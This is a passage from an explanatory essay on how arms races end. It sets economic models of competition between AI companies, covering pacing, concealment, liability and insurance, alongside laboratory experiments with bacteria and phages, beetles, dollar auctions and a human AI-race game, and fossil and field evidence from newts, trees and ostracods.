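- **Danger above 10 per cent.** A firm gains by slowing down even if its rival always races, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

If the safety threshold rises at 80 per cent of top speed, the two cut-offs fall to 1 and 4 per cent, so faster safety progress makes pacing easier. But firms already far above the threshold may keep racing even in a dangerous world, because safety would take too long to catch up.

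Companies can also hide progress by using a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the original numbers and a discount rate of 10 per cent, implies that pacing can continue despite up to about 11 months of concealment if the danger is 3 per cent a year, and up to about seven years if it is 6 per cent. An outside evaluator who tracked internal models would shorten the concealment and might make an agreement possible if the danger is 3 per cent.

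This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. The findings differ because a team that chooses only once can respond to a close rival only by taking fewer safety precautions, while a firm that can change speed can slow down when its rival does. Even then, better monitoring may backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops cannot restart, Fudenberg and Koh found that somewhat faster detection can lead moderately trusting firms to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping themselves. If detection becomes fast enough, stopping immediately is possible again.

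### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, each firm expects the arrival of AGI to leave it worse off but keeps racing.

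A made-up example shows how staying in a race can be rational even when every firm expects a net loss. The winner gets 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 100 if there is one, whether it races or not. With two firms equally likely to win and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, each expects 0.8 × 50 − 20 = 20. With five such firms and a 40 per cent chance, each expects 0.6 × 20 − 40 = −28. If one of the five leaves and the chance falls to 35 per cent, the firm that left expects −35, which is worse than the −28 it expected by staying. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

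The economists argue that this may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions. A rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them. They also find that one firm's credible commitment to caution should make its rivals slow down. Gan is less optimistic. If one of his three companies adopts the common-rule pace alone, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 per cent. A small act of restraint could make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what the companies are otherwise worth.

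### What the models imply about different endings

Gan's model gives numbers for several ways in which the race could change:

| Change to the three-company race | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| A fourth company joins | 15 months | 81% |
| One company leaves | 28 months | 53% |
| The prize falls from a half to a quarter of industry value | 29 months | 49% |
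| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule has no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

Gan does not report the risk if compute grows more slowly, but his equations allow a rough calculation. If compute stopped growing at the start of the takeoff and companies kept putting half of it into research, the takeoff would last about 32 months and the risk would be about 63 per cent. But the value of a month would then be less than the 8.3 per cent that racing companies require, so they would raise their research share. At the maximum share of 95 per cent, the takeoff would last 23 months and the risk would be about 77 per cent, slightly worse than before. Real companies would probably not go this far, because they need revenue from customers, which the model leaves out.

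The other models disagree about this ending, so a physical limit on compute is not reliably good for safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lower top speed makes pacing easier, provided safety research does not slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect depends on the number of firms. When there are few, giving each one more resources can lower the risk because some of the extra goes to safety, so a shortage could raise the risk.

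**A rival leaves.** In all these models, having fewer racers usually reduces the danger. With a single company, Gan's requirement for accepting delay falls to that of the common rule. However, he assumes that the remaining companies' compute stays the same, and the benefit might be smaller if a bankrupt company's chips went to its rivals. A large lead has uncertain effects while rivals keep trying. It makes the leader safer in *Racing to the Precipice*, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the leader may prefer to keep racing and hold its lead.

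**The prize shrinks.** Companies have less reason to hurry when winning is less valuable, for example if customers could easily switch to a later model. In the extreme case, every company publishes its findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each company's research moves all of them forward, so the companies in Gan's model slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real open-weight releases fall short of this because they come after a delay and leave some research secret. They also help foreign rivals.

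**A single rule that everyone accepts** is by far the safest ending in Gan's model, but only if the rule allows a long delay. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the risk is still 47 per cent. The rule also needs enforcement, because speeding up in secret would improve a company's chance of winning the prize as much as before.

A catastrophe ends the race in these models, so we can't learn from them how racers would respond to a disaster they survived. Tan's *The Suicide Region* does consider smaller accidents that serve as warnings, and finds that they do not stop the race.

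### When competition makes companies more careful

In the models so far, safety only slows companies down, but customers also pay for it. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes deletes its users' files. Fixing the problem costs the company 5, but otherwise it would lose users worth 8 to a rival, so it makes the fix. A monopolist might not, because its users would have nowhere else to go. In such cases competition raises safety spending, and companies may start to compete on reliability instead of capability.

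Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that market forces add to the pressure of legal liability for product accidents and small risks. Market forces work best when buyers bear the harm themselves and can tell which product is safer. If buyers know less about the risks than the seller, a company can lose sales by spending on precautions they don't see.

The argument is much weaker for catastrophic harm to outsiders, who are not customers and so can't switch to another company. They can sue, but they can't recover more than the company owns. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. Suppose a company worth 100 runs a 1 per cent risk of causing damage of 1,000. The expected damage is 10, but the company expects to pay only 1. It would refuse a precaution that costs 3 and removes the risk entirely, although society would gain 7. A major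 accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company has a reason to leave some of the prevention to others.

Tan finds that private liability above a certain threshold could stop the race. But a company destroyed by a catastrophe couldn't pay damages, so somebody would have to charge for the risk in advance. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. The insurer could charge riskier developers more or refuse to cover them. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments require it.

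## Laboratory experiments with microbes, insects and people

Researchers can repeat a race in a laboratory and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with navies or AI companies. Experiments are therefore a good way to test some of the mechanisms in the models, such as a race stopping when the drawbacks of escalating further outweigh the benefits.

### Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

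Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. The phages in these experiments attach to a molecule on the bacterium's surface, multiply inside the cell and burst it. Bacteria can evolve to change or lose that molecule, and phages can then evolve to attach to the changed molecule or to a different one. Bacteria divide several times a day, so hundreds of generations take only months.

In a typical experiment, researchers put bacteria and phages in a tube of broth and move 1 per cent of the mixture to fresh broth every two days. They freeze samples along the way so that they can later run a time-shift test, which exposes bacteria from one date to phages from another. If both sides have been escalating, phages infect bacteria from the past more easily than those of their own time, and have most trouble with bacteria from the future. The results look different if each side keeps changing type without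 becoming stronger overall. Phages from the tenth transfer might then do well against bacteria from the ninth but fail against those from the second, because they have lost the ability to infect them.

In 2002, Buckling and Rainey reported clear escalation in an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and Φ2, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). The bacteria came to resist a widening range of phages, and the phages came to infect a widening range of bacteria. In *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (2014), Koskella and Brockhurst report that the two species have kept evolving against each other for about 450 bacterial generations in such experiments.

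Many earlier races, mostly with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, had ended almost at once. Koskella and Brockhurst count between half a cycle and one and a half cycles in them. In a full cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then evolve to overcome it. Each race ended in a decisive win for the bacteria, which evolved a resistance that the phages couldn't overcome. The biologists Lenski and Levin argued that bacteria have the easier task, because many mutations can alter or remove the surface molecule that a phage attaches to, but few will make a phage fit a new one. However, in a more recent experiment, a phage evolved to attach to a different molecule on *E. coli*, and a long race followed. An apparent decisive win may therefore last only until the losing side finds another method.

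The escalation that Buckling and Rainey saw doesn't continue for ever either. Hall, Scanlan and colleagues studied the same bacterium and phage in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), using infection tests and the gene for the tail fibre, which helps determine what a phage can infect. According to Koskella and Brockhurst, for the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations, new resistance mutations spread through the bacteria, followed by phage mutations that overcame them. Then the range of phages that bacteria could resist and the range of bacteria that phages could infect both levelled off.

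Hall and colleagues attribute this to the growing disadvantages of further escalation. Resistance mutations damage surface molecules that the bacteria need for other purposes, and phages that infect many types of bacteria seem to grow more slowly. The mutations needed for further escalation were available. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* points out that some populations contained phages able to infect every bacterium and bacteria able to resist every phage, yet resistance and infectivity still levelled off at intermediate values. These disadvantages impose the same kind of physical limit as in the tree-height model.

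At this point, phages adapted to the most common bacteria, which gave rare types of bacteria an advantage until they became common themselves. Biologists call this fluctuating selection, and it can go on indefinitely. This outcome resembles displacement, since the two sides stopped getting stronger but kept competing, and neither disarmed.

How much resistance harms the bacteria also depends on what they must give up. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) describes an experiment with six phages and another species of *Pseudomonas*. Phages that attached to hair-like structures the bacteria needed for swimming produced fluctuating selection, while phages that attached to a different surface molecule produced an arms race.

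Buckingham and Ashby warn that fluctuating selection can look like escalation in a short experiment if researchers see only the rising part of a cycle. A few years of growing investment in AI could mislead us in the same way.

### Changing the food supply

In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (2014), Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues grew six communities of the bacterium *P. fluorescens* and its phage Φ2 in rich broth, and six in broth with a tenth of the nutrients, for 12 transfers, or about 80 bacterial generations. They took 20 bacteria and 20 phages from each community on six dates, and tested each bacterium against that community's phages from all six dates, for a total of 14,400 tests per community.

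Escalation was clear in five of the six rich-food communities but only two of the six poor-food ones. In three of the poor-food communities, resistance and infectivity rose and fell with no lasting trend. Bacteria that resisted many phages evolved there too, but bacteria that resisted fewer often replaced them.

A mathematical model by the same team suggests two reasons. When food is scarce, resistance reduces bacteria's fitness more, and it benefits them less because sparser populations meet fewer phages. Either effect alone can turn escalation into cycles. If food becomes scarcer still, the model predicts a steady intermediate level or a lasting mixture of types, and eventually that neither side puts any resources into the race.

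Only the food differed between the two groups, so this is strong evidence that scarcity can stop escalation without ruining any of the competitors. It is less clear that abundant food keeps a race going indefinitely, because eighty generations falls well within the early period in which Hall and colleagues also saw escalation. The rich-food communities might have levelled off later.

More food can also end a race by helping one side win. *The Impact of Resource Availability on Bacterial Resistance to Phages in Soil* reports an experiment with the same bacterium and phage. After the researchers added nutrients, the bacteria became about ten times as numerous and much better at resisting the phages around them, and the phages died out in four of six replicates. Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013) found in *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective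 sweeps* that switching quickly between rich and poor food slowed the race, because useful mutations had less time to spread before conditions changed.

Experiments in nutrient-rich broth may make escalation look more common than it is in nature. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes phages from horse chestnut leaves that were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting bacteria from four months earlier, which is a sign of fluctuating selection rather than escalation.

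If AI companies depend on investors' money as bacteria depend on food, these results suggest that a funding squeeze could halt escalation among the companies before any of them fails. But the bacteria in nutrient-poor broth saved resources by giving up the contested trait itself, while a company short of money could cut spending on safety instead.

### What beetles lose when their horns grow

Male dung beetles of the genus *Onthophagus* use their horns to fight over the tunnels where females lay eggs. In 1996 the biologist Douglas Emlen reported breeding one species for either long or short horns relative to body size. After seven generations, the long-horned lines had clearly longer horns than the short-horned lines at the same body size, and their males began to grow horns at smaller body sizes.

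Nijhout and Emlen showed in 1998 that the beetles bred for longer horns also had smaller eyes. Horns and eyes grow mostly after the larva has stopped feeding, so they draw on a fixed store of resources. Simmons and Emlen found a similar trade-off in another species in 2006. Males that they prevented from growing horns developed relatively larger testes.

Emlen decided which males would breed, so the beetles weren't in a race. The experiments therefore can't show when escalation stops, but they do show that it can harm other traits, because the beetles' eyes shrank as their horns grew over seven generations. Somebody who judged the beetles only by their horns would have missed this. An AI company that managers and investors judge only by its models' capability might similarly neglect safety work that needs the same compute and researchers. Unlike a larva that has stopped feeding, though, the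 company can get more resources by raising money.

### The dollar auction

People can foresee losses, but they may escalate anyway. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder. The second-highest bidder must also pay their bid but gets nothing.

Suppose one bidder has offered 95 cents and a rival has offered $1. The first bidder can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the rival then quits. If the first bidder raises, the rival faces almost the same choice, between losing $1 and bidding $1.10. The same reasoning applies when the bids reach $5. Shubik wrote that the two bidders together often paid between $3 and $5 for the dollar.

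Each raise can be reasonable on its own. A new bid commits the bidder to another 10 cents and wins a dollar if the rival quits, so it is worth making if the rival has more than a 10 per cent chance of quitting. As in the war of attrition, the money already committed makes no difference to this decision. The bidders lose because they both keep reasoning this way.

The psychologist Allan Teger ran many such auctions and described them in his 1980 book *Too Much Invested to Quit*. Bidding usually went past a dollar. Most participants at first hoped to make money, but later they wanted to limit their losses, and many ended up wanting to beat the other bidder.

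The bidding can stop because one side runs out of money or gives up, or because the two agree to share the dollar. A known budget could in principle stop it much earlier, as Barry O'Neill showed in 1986. Suppose each bidder has $2.50, bids go up in steps of 5 cents, and nobody raises unless there is something to gain:

- Nobody can top a bid of $2.50. A bidder who has already offered $1.55 would gladly go to $2.50, because that means paying 95 cents more to win a dollar.
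- A bid of $1.55 therefore wins. The rival, who has offered less, could beat it only by jumping to $2.50, which would mean paying at least a dollar more.
- By the same reasoning, a bidder who has offered 60 cents would gladly go to $1.55. An opening bid of 60 cents therefore wins immediately.

Real bidders rarely know each other's budgets or reason this far ahead. The auction also exaggerates how readily people in general escalate, because the final two bidders are the most eager. It is harsher on the loser than most commercial races, since an AI company that comes second keeps its models, chips and customers.

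### Spending too much to win

In the Tullock contest described earlier, theory predicts that two rivals competing for a prize of 100 will spend 25 each. Roman Sheremeta's 2013 review of 30 experiments found that laboratory participants typically spent 72 per cent more than predicted. Here, that would mean spending 43 each, which would cut each rival's expected profit from 25 to 7. The 2015 survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta also found that overspending was common, with large differences between individuals.

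People overspend in contests partly because they enjoy winning. In a 2010 experiment by Sheremeta, more than 40 per cent of participants spent money to win a prize worth nothing. Another reason is that the odds are hard to grasp. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy reported in 2020 that participants spent less at first, and adjusted faster towards the most profitable amount, when the contest was run as a familiar ticket raffle.

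In 2020, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam varied how much participants could spend competing for a prize, without changing how much theory predicted they would spend. Spending rose when the budget went from low to medium but fell when it went from medium to high. They think participants with more money cared less about winning, because spending also fell when people with a medium budget received a separate fixed payment. So we can't assume that people respond to having more resources as bacteria do.

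### A race between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let people choose between going faster and being careful, a choice missing from the contests above. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and 340 completed the experiment. The average age was about 28, and 44 per cent were South African. The researchers paired each person with one anonymous opponent and asked both to act for companies competing for "technological supremacy".

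In each round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race was expected to last nine rounds. At the end, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Throughout the race, both players could see each other's past choices, position and risk.

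Only winners, including players who tied, risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points if both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
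| Expected points if both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Expected points for always choosing Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| How often participants chose Unsafe after the first round | 64% | 56% | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 per cent, two players do much better if both always choose Safe. But that leaves them tied, and a single Unsafe choice is enough to put one of them ahead. In a nine-round race with a 60 per cent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would expect about 103 points and face a 7 per cent risk of a setback. Always choosing Safe, whatever the rival does, is therefore never stable in this game, even when the danger is high.

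Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe equally often at 60 and 90 per cent. People who had taken bigger risks in a separate gambling task did not choose it more often than others.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how the first participants behaved. This group chose Unsafe more often, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the group was recruited later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. After the researchers adjust for such differences and for partners' influence on each other, the effect could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that greater danger makes people more careful.

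### Did players copy their rivals or panic when behind?

The best-known findings of the experiment come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan in advance. In their main analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe was more likely to switch to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen it, by enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. Another analysis allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others overall. In that analysis, the same effect raises a 50 per cent chance to only 57 per cent and could be due to chance. So some of what looks like copying may come from some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

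The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind was estimated to raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 per cent. This effect is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being one step further behind was estimated to lower a 50 per cent chance to about 46 per cent. Players who were behind may sometimes have taken more risks to catch up, but the experiment doesn't show that they generally did.

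Copying can also promote safety, because a player who responds to a rival's risk-taking may respond to its caution too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing relies on this behaviour. Participants in this experiment could see every choice, but they couldn't talk, make an agreement or stop the race, so the experiment can't show whether they would have agreed to a limit or kept to it.

It also leaves out the hazard externality, because an Unsafe choice never increased the danger to the other player or to anyone outside the game. Players who lost were not exposed to setbacks. We don't know whether participants would have been more careful if their choices had endangered other people.

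### From £2 prizes to AI companies

The exact percentages are a poor guide to how companies would behave, because the stakes were so small. Somebody playing for £2 may choose Unsafe out of curiosity or boredom, while a company's directors have months to decide and advisers to warn them. Most contest experiments use students, who often spend less after some practice. Company directors have more business experience than students, but nobody has practised racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists.

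Companies can also try to end a race by merging, negotiating or asking for regulation, which the participants could not do. But their leaders spend other people's money, so they may feel the cost of escalation less than a student losing her own.

Escalation in the broth stopped because natural selection acted directly on the bacteria. A bacterium too burdened by its resistance leaves fewer descendants, so less burdened types soon replace it. An AI company may not face such a direct check. It can lose money for years if investors keep funding it, so its losses might come too late to stop it from escalating. The damage from neglected safety may also fall on other people, in which case it might not restrain the company.

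## Evidence from living species and the fossil record

Races in nature can last millions of years, and nobody can rerun them under different conditions, so biologists infer their history by comparing places where the same two species meet or rock layers of different ages. These comparisons offer possible cases of every ending listed earlier except an agreed or imposed limit.

### Poisonous newts and resistant snakes

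*Taricha* newts, which live in western North America, carry a poison called tetrodotoxin in their skin. It blocks the sodium channels that nerves and muscles need to send signals, and the most toxic newts contain enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Some common garter snakes can eat the newts because mutations have changed the shape of the snakes' sodium channels. The resistant snakes tend to crawl more slowly.

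Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared newts and snakes at 28 sites from British Columbia to southern California. They measured the toxin in skin samples from 383 newts. They also used earlier tests of 2,449 snakes, in which researchers timed a snake's crawl, injected it with toxin and timed it again. They then calculated how much toxin an average adult female snake would have to swallow to slow to 85, 50 or 15 per cent of her normal speed. The toxin has no useful effect if the snake keeps more than 85 per cent of her speed, but below 15 per cent she is paralysed or dies, and the newt gets away.

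The race can continue at a site only if differences in toxin and resistance sometimes affect which animals survive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the local snakes slow to 85 per cent of their normal speed only after swallowing 5 milligrams of toxin, and the most toxic newt there contains 2. Every snake can then eat every newt. A little more toxin would not save a newt, and a little more resistance would not help a snake, so neither side puts pressure on the other to escalate. Hanifin and colleagues call this a mismatch.

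The newts and snakes were mismatched at 10 of the 28 sites, and the snakes were ahead at all ten. At six of these, the newts had little or no toxin, and the snakes were about as resistant as related species that have never lived with toxic newts. The race had probably never begun there, although both species might have escalated long ago and then lost their toxin and resistance.

At the other four sites, all in California, the newts were moderately to highly toxic, but the snakes were the most resistant known. Hanifin and colleagues infer that both sides had escalated until the snakes escaped from the race. At one of these sites, the snakes' extreme resistance comes from a change to a single amino acid in the sodium channel, so the resistance could have spread quickly. Newts at Benton, Oregon, carry extremely high levels of toxin, so the California newts had apparently not reached a physical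 limit.

This is a reasonable reading of the data, but the data cover only one point in time, so they don't show a population escaping. The four sites are also in two regions with related snakes, so they may represent only one or two separate escapes.

A later study makes it less certain that snakes and newts were reacting to each other everywhere. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey population structure*, found no mismatches at nine sites in Washington and Oregon. They did not include California, so they did not retest the escapes. The snakes' resistance varied with the local newts' toxin levels, as expected in a race. But the newts' toxin levels mostly followed the genetic relationships among newt populations, and after accounting for these, the snakes' resistance explained no further variation in toxin levels.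 Hague and colleagues still think a two-sided race produced the extreme levels in places such as central Oregon. Elsewhere, the snakes may have been adapting to newts that were not responding to them. Smith raised the same problem with military budgets, which can rise together without either country reacting to the other.

If the snakes did escape, they won decisively, even though the predator should lose under the life-dinner principle. This may be because a predator that attacks poisonous prey risks more than a missed meal. At the four sites, the prey are still poisonous and the snakes are still resistant.

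An AI company might also gain a large lead from one discovery, but its rivals could copy the method or hire the people who know it. Newts can't acquire a snake's mutation or quickly evolve a way to overcome it.

### How tall a tree can grow

The best-studied physical limit on an escalating trait is probably the height of coast redwoods, the tallest trees alive. Evaporation from the leaves pulls water up through the wood, which puts the water under tension, and a taller tree needs more tension. Koch, Sillett and colleagues climbed redwoods and measured it for *How Water Climbs to the Top of a 112-Meter-tall Tree* (2006). The tension rose by about a tenth of an atmosphere per metre of height, roughly the amount needed to hold water up against gravity. Too much tension lets air bubbles form in the wood and block the flow. Leaves reduce this risk by closing their pores, but they then take in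 less carbon dioxide. On dry-season days, photosynthesis near the treetops fell by a third between mid-morning and mid-afternoon.

Two years earlier, Koch, Sillett and Jennings (2004), in *The limits to tree height*, had extrapolated from measurements at different heights and estimated that a redwood could reach 122 to 130 metres if nothing broke it. Netting (2009), in *Limitations within "The Limits to Tree Height"*, questioned how they reached this figure. Koch and Sillett defended it in the same issue of the journal, partly by arguing that trees repair blocked wood slowly and incompletely. The tallest known living redwood is about 116 metres, so the estimate is at least plausible. Taller ones may have existed before loggers cut 95 per cent of the original forest.

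Most trees never get near this height. In the plant height game described earlier, growth stops when another metre uses more resources than it brings in, which happens at a much lower height on dry or infertile sites. Even in redwoods, water stress slows growth well before it makes growth impossible. Calculating the largest data centre that engineers could build would similarly give only an upper bound on the AI race, which might stop far below it.

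### Why a few animals grow enormous weapons

Most animals have small weapons. Douglas Emlen, whose beetle-breeding experiments appeared in the previous section, argued in his 2014 book *Animal Weapons* that extreme ones evolve only under three conditions:

- **Intense competition.** A few males father most of the young, so winning brings a very large reward. In one long-term study of African elephants, 53 of 89 males never mated.
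- **A resource that one animal can defend.** A male can guard a burrow with a female inside, but he can't guard a whole fallen tree, because rivals can reach it from every side.
- **Duels.** Rivals meet one at a time, so the better-armed male usually wins. In a brawl, a third animal can attack the strongest fighter from behind or slip past him.

The largest weapons often prevent fights. A big male fiddler crab may have a claw as heavy as the rest of his body. In *'Animal Weapons' Offer Lessons for Human Arms Race*, Emlen told the American broadcaster VOA that males wave their claws at each other and the smaller male usually walks away. Animals with huge weapons therefore "hardly ever fight". A big claw is a believable threat because a weak crab can't spare the resources to grow one.

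In Emlen's account, these races collapse in several ways. A weapon can become such a burden to grow and carry that a larger one no longer brings more offspring. Rivals can also avoid the fight, as when small male dung beetles dig side tunnels to reach a female while a larger male guards the entrance. Large horns remain worth having only as long as few small males succeed. The race can also stop if one of the three conditions disappears, for example if males begin to form lasting pairs with females and no longer fight over every mating.

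Emlen's theory rests largely on comparisons between species. Dung beetles that fight in tunnels tend to have large horns, while those that scramble over balls of dung in the open don't. But tunnels both create duels and make females easier to defend, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the second and third conditions.

### Duels between computer players

*Cybernetic combatants support the importance of duels in the evolution of extreme weapons* (Fea, Boisseau and colleagues, 2020) tested the duel condition by itself in the war game *StarCraft 2*. The game's built-in computer players gather resources, build armies and fight until one is left. The researchers gave one player an advantage, either a higher skill setting or units that could absorb 20 per cent more damage. That player then fought one to six ordinary players, who also fought each other. The researchers ran 30 battles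 for each combination.

If the players were equal, each should win half of its duels and a seventh of its seven-way battles. The stronger player won far more than half of its duels, but its advantage shrank as the number of opponents grew, and in battles with more than four players it won less than an equal share. Fea and colleagues suggest that it may have taken more territory than it could manage, or attacked too early and exhausted itself. Weaker players seemed to do relatively better in crowded battles, but this trend could be due to chance.

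The same pattern appeared when one player had advanced weapons and every opponent had a larger army of basic units. All the armies started next to each other in this version, so the result did not depend on who gathered resources faster. When no player had a built-in advantage, early spending on better technology also coincided with victory more often in duels than in battles among four or eight players.

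These experiments show that strength can be worth more in a duel, which is one step in Emlen's argument. They don't show escalation, because the computer players didn't evolve or change their spending in response to earlier defeats. Real animals could also react to a strong rival by forming alliances.

It isn't clear whether competition between AI companies resembles a duel. With several frontier developers, it looks more like a brawl, in which case Emlen's theory would predict a weaker incentive to escalate. But when a customer tests two models side by side and buys the better one, the contest is close to a duel, however many companies there are. In Gan's model, contrary to Emlen's theory, adding a fourth company makes the race faster. The makers of cheap open-weight models may resemble the small beetles. If enough customers are satisfied with a model that is a few months behind, being first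 will be worth less.

### Does costly competition kill species?

Extreme weapons could also end a race by making the whole species more likely to die out. The best fossil test comes from ostracods, tiny crustaceans with a hinged shell. In one large group, males have longer shells than females, which makes room for a sperm pump and copulatory organs. These can fill up to a third of the body, as Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2017) note in *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism in Cyprideis species*. The males probably compete through the quantity or delivery of their sperm rather than by fighting. Because the shells fossilise well, researchers can estimate from them how much the males of an extinct species invested in this competition.

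Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018), in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, did so for 93 species that lived in what is now Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago. The last fossil found of a species is rarely its last member, so they used a statistical method that separates the chance of surviving from the chance of leaving a fossil.

| Male investment | Extinction rate per million years | Chance of dying out within a million years | Expected duration of the species |
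|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.64 | 47% | 1.6 million years |
| Lowest | 0.06 | 6% | 15.5 million years |

The link remained after the researchers accounted for how widespread each species was and its family. They found similar results in rocks several hundred kilometres away in Alabama.

This is strong evidence that the two went together in these animals, but the tenfold difference is between the extremes, and the study covers a single group. Martins and colleagues note that competition for mates could in theory protect a species by removing harmful mutations, and some laboratory experiments have found that it speeds up adaptation. The fossils also don't show that any species evolved itself to extinction, as happens in the mathematical models. A more likely explanation is that competing used up resources that males could otherwise have used to survive a change in their environment. An AI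 industry that spent everything on capability might be similarly unprepared for an accident or a financial crisis.

### The Irish elk's antlers

The Irish elk is much more famous but provides weaker evidence. This giant deer had antlers that could span more than three metres and weigh about 40 kilograms. Some early biologists believed that the antlers had kept evolving to be larger through an inner momentum until the animal could no longer cope with them. In 1974 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould measured dozens of skulls and antlers and compared them with those of other deer. Larger species of deer have disproportionately large antlers, and the Irish elk's were about as large as its body size would predict. Gould thought that males used them for display and that a change in climate killed the species.

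Moen, Pastor and Cohen revived part of the older idea in 1999. They calculated the energy and minerals a male needed to regrow his antlers every year. When the climate cooled near the end of the last ice age, plants became less nutritious, and smaller antlers would have helped males survive. But large antlers may still have helped them attract females or compete with rivals. On this view, the race made the deer less able to adapt to an external shock.

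In 2004 Stuart and colleagues reported that the Irish elk, or giant deer, had survived in western Siberia until about 7,700 years ago, thousands of years after it disappeared from Ireland, so the cold period can't explain the whole species' extinction. Antlers might still have weakened some populations, but only males grew them, and a few surviving males can father many calves. The dispute remains open, so the Irish elk is a poor example of a race that ended in extinction.

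### Drilling snails after mass extinctions

Moon snails eat clams and other snails by drilling a bevelled hole through the shell. The hole survives in the fossil, so palaeontologists can count the animals the snails killed. A hole that stops partway is evidence of a failed attack.

Kelley and Hansen (1993), in *Evolution of the Naticid Gastropod Predator-Prey System*, examined more than 40,000 shells from the Gulf and Atlantic coasts of the United States. The shells cover the mass extinction about 66 million years ago, which also killed the large dinosaurs, and a smaller series of extinctions around the end of the Eocene, about 34 million years ago. These are the results from some of the rock formations, in order of age:

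| Period | Formation | Clams killed by drilling | Snails killed by drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Cretaceous | Providence | 19% | 6% |
| End of the Cretaceous | Corsicana | 6% | Not measured |
| Soon after the mass extinction | Kincaid | 3% | Not measured |
| Later in the early Paleocene | Brightseat | 33% | 38% |
| Early Eocene | Bashi | 42% | 20% |
| Late Eocene | Moodys Branch | 9% | 11% |
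| Early Oligocene | Red Bluff | 24% | 12% |

Drilling rose sharply after the mass extinction, fell in the later Eocene and rose again in the Oligocene. But drilling of clams was already low just before the mass extinction, and Kelley and Hansen warn that the Corsicana and Kincaid samples are small and poorly preserved. Rates also varied between places, ranging from 7 to 39 per cent in middle Eocene rocks of about the same age, so a difference between two formations may partly reflect where the samples came from.

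Kelley and Hansen later proposed that mass extinctions had killed the most heavily armoured prey and left the drilling snails with easier victims. Prey would then have rebuilt their defences, and drilling would have levelled off and declined. In *Naticid Gastropod Predation in the Paleogene of the Gulf and Atlantic Coastal Plains* (2001), their database, which had grown to 150,000 specimens, supported the repeated cycles of drilling but did not confirm that armoured prey had been more likely to go extinct. In *Non-selectivity in extinction of bivalves in the Late Cretaceous* (1995), McClure and Bohonak had examined shell thickness among other traits and concluded that the extinction of clams on the same coasts was not selective.

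This evidence gives little support to the idea that a sudden shock removes the most heavily armed competitors first. Ostracods fit the idea only partly. In *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*, Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020) found fewer species with very high male investment after the mass extinction, but also fewer with very low investment. Much of the shift away from high investment came from evolution within the surviving groups, so some lineages appear to have reduced their investment without dying out.

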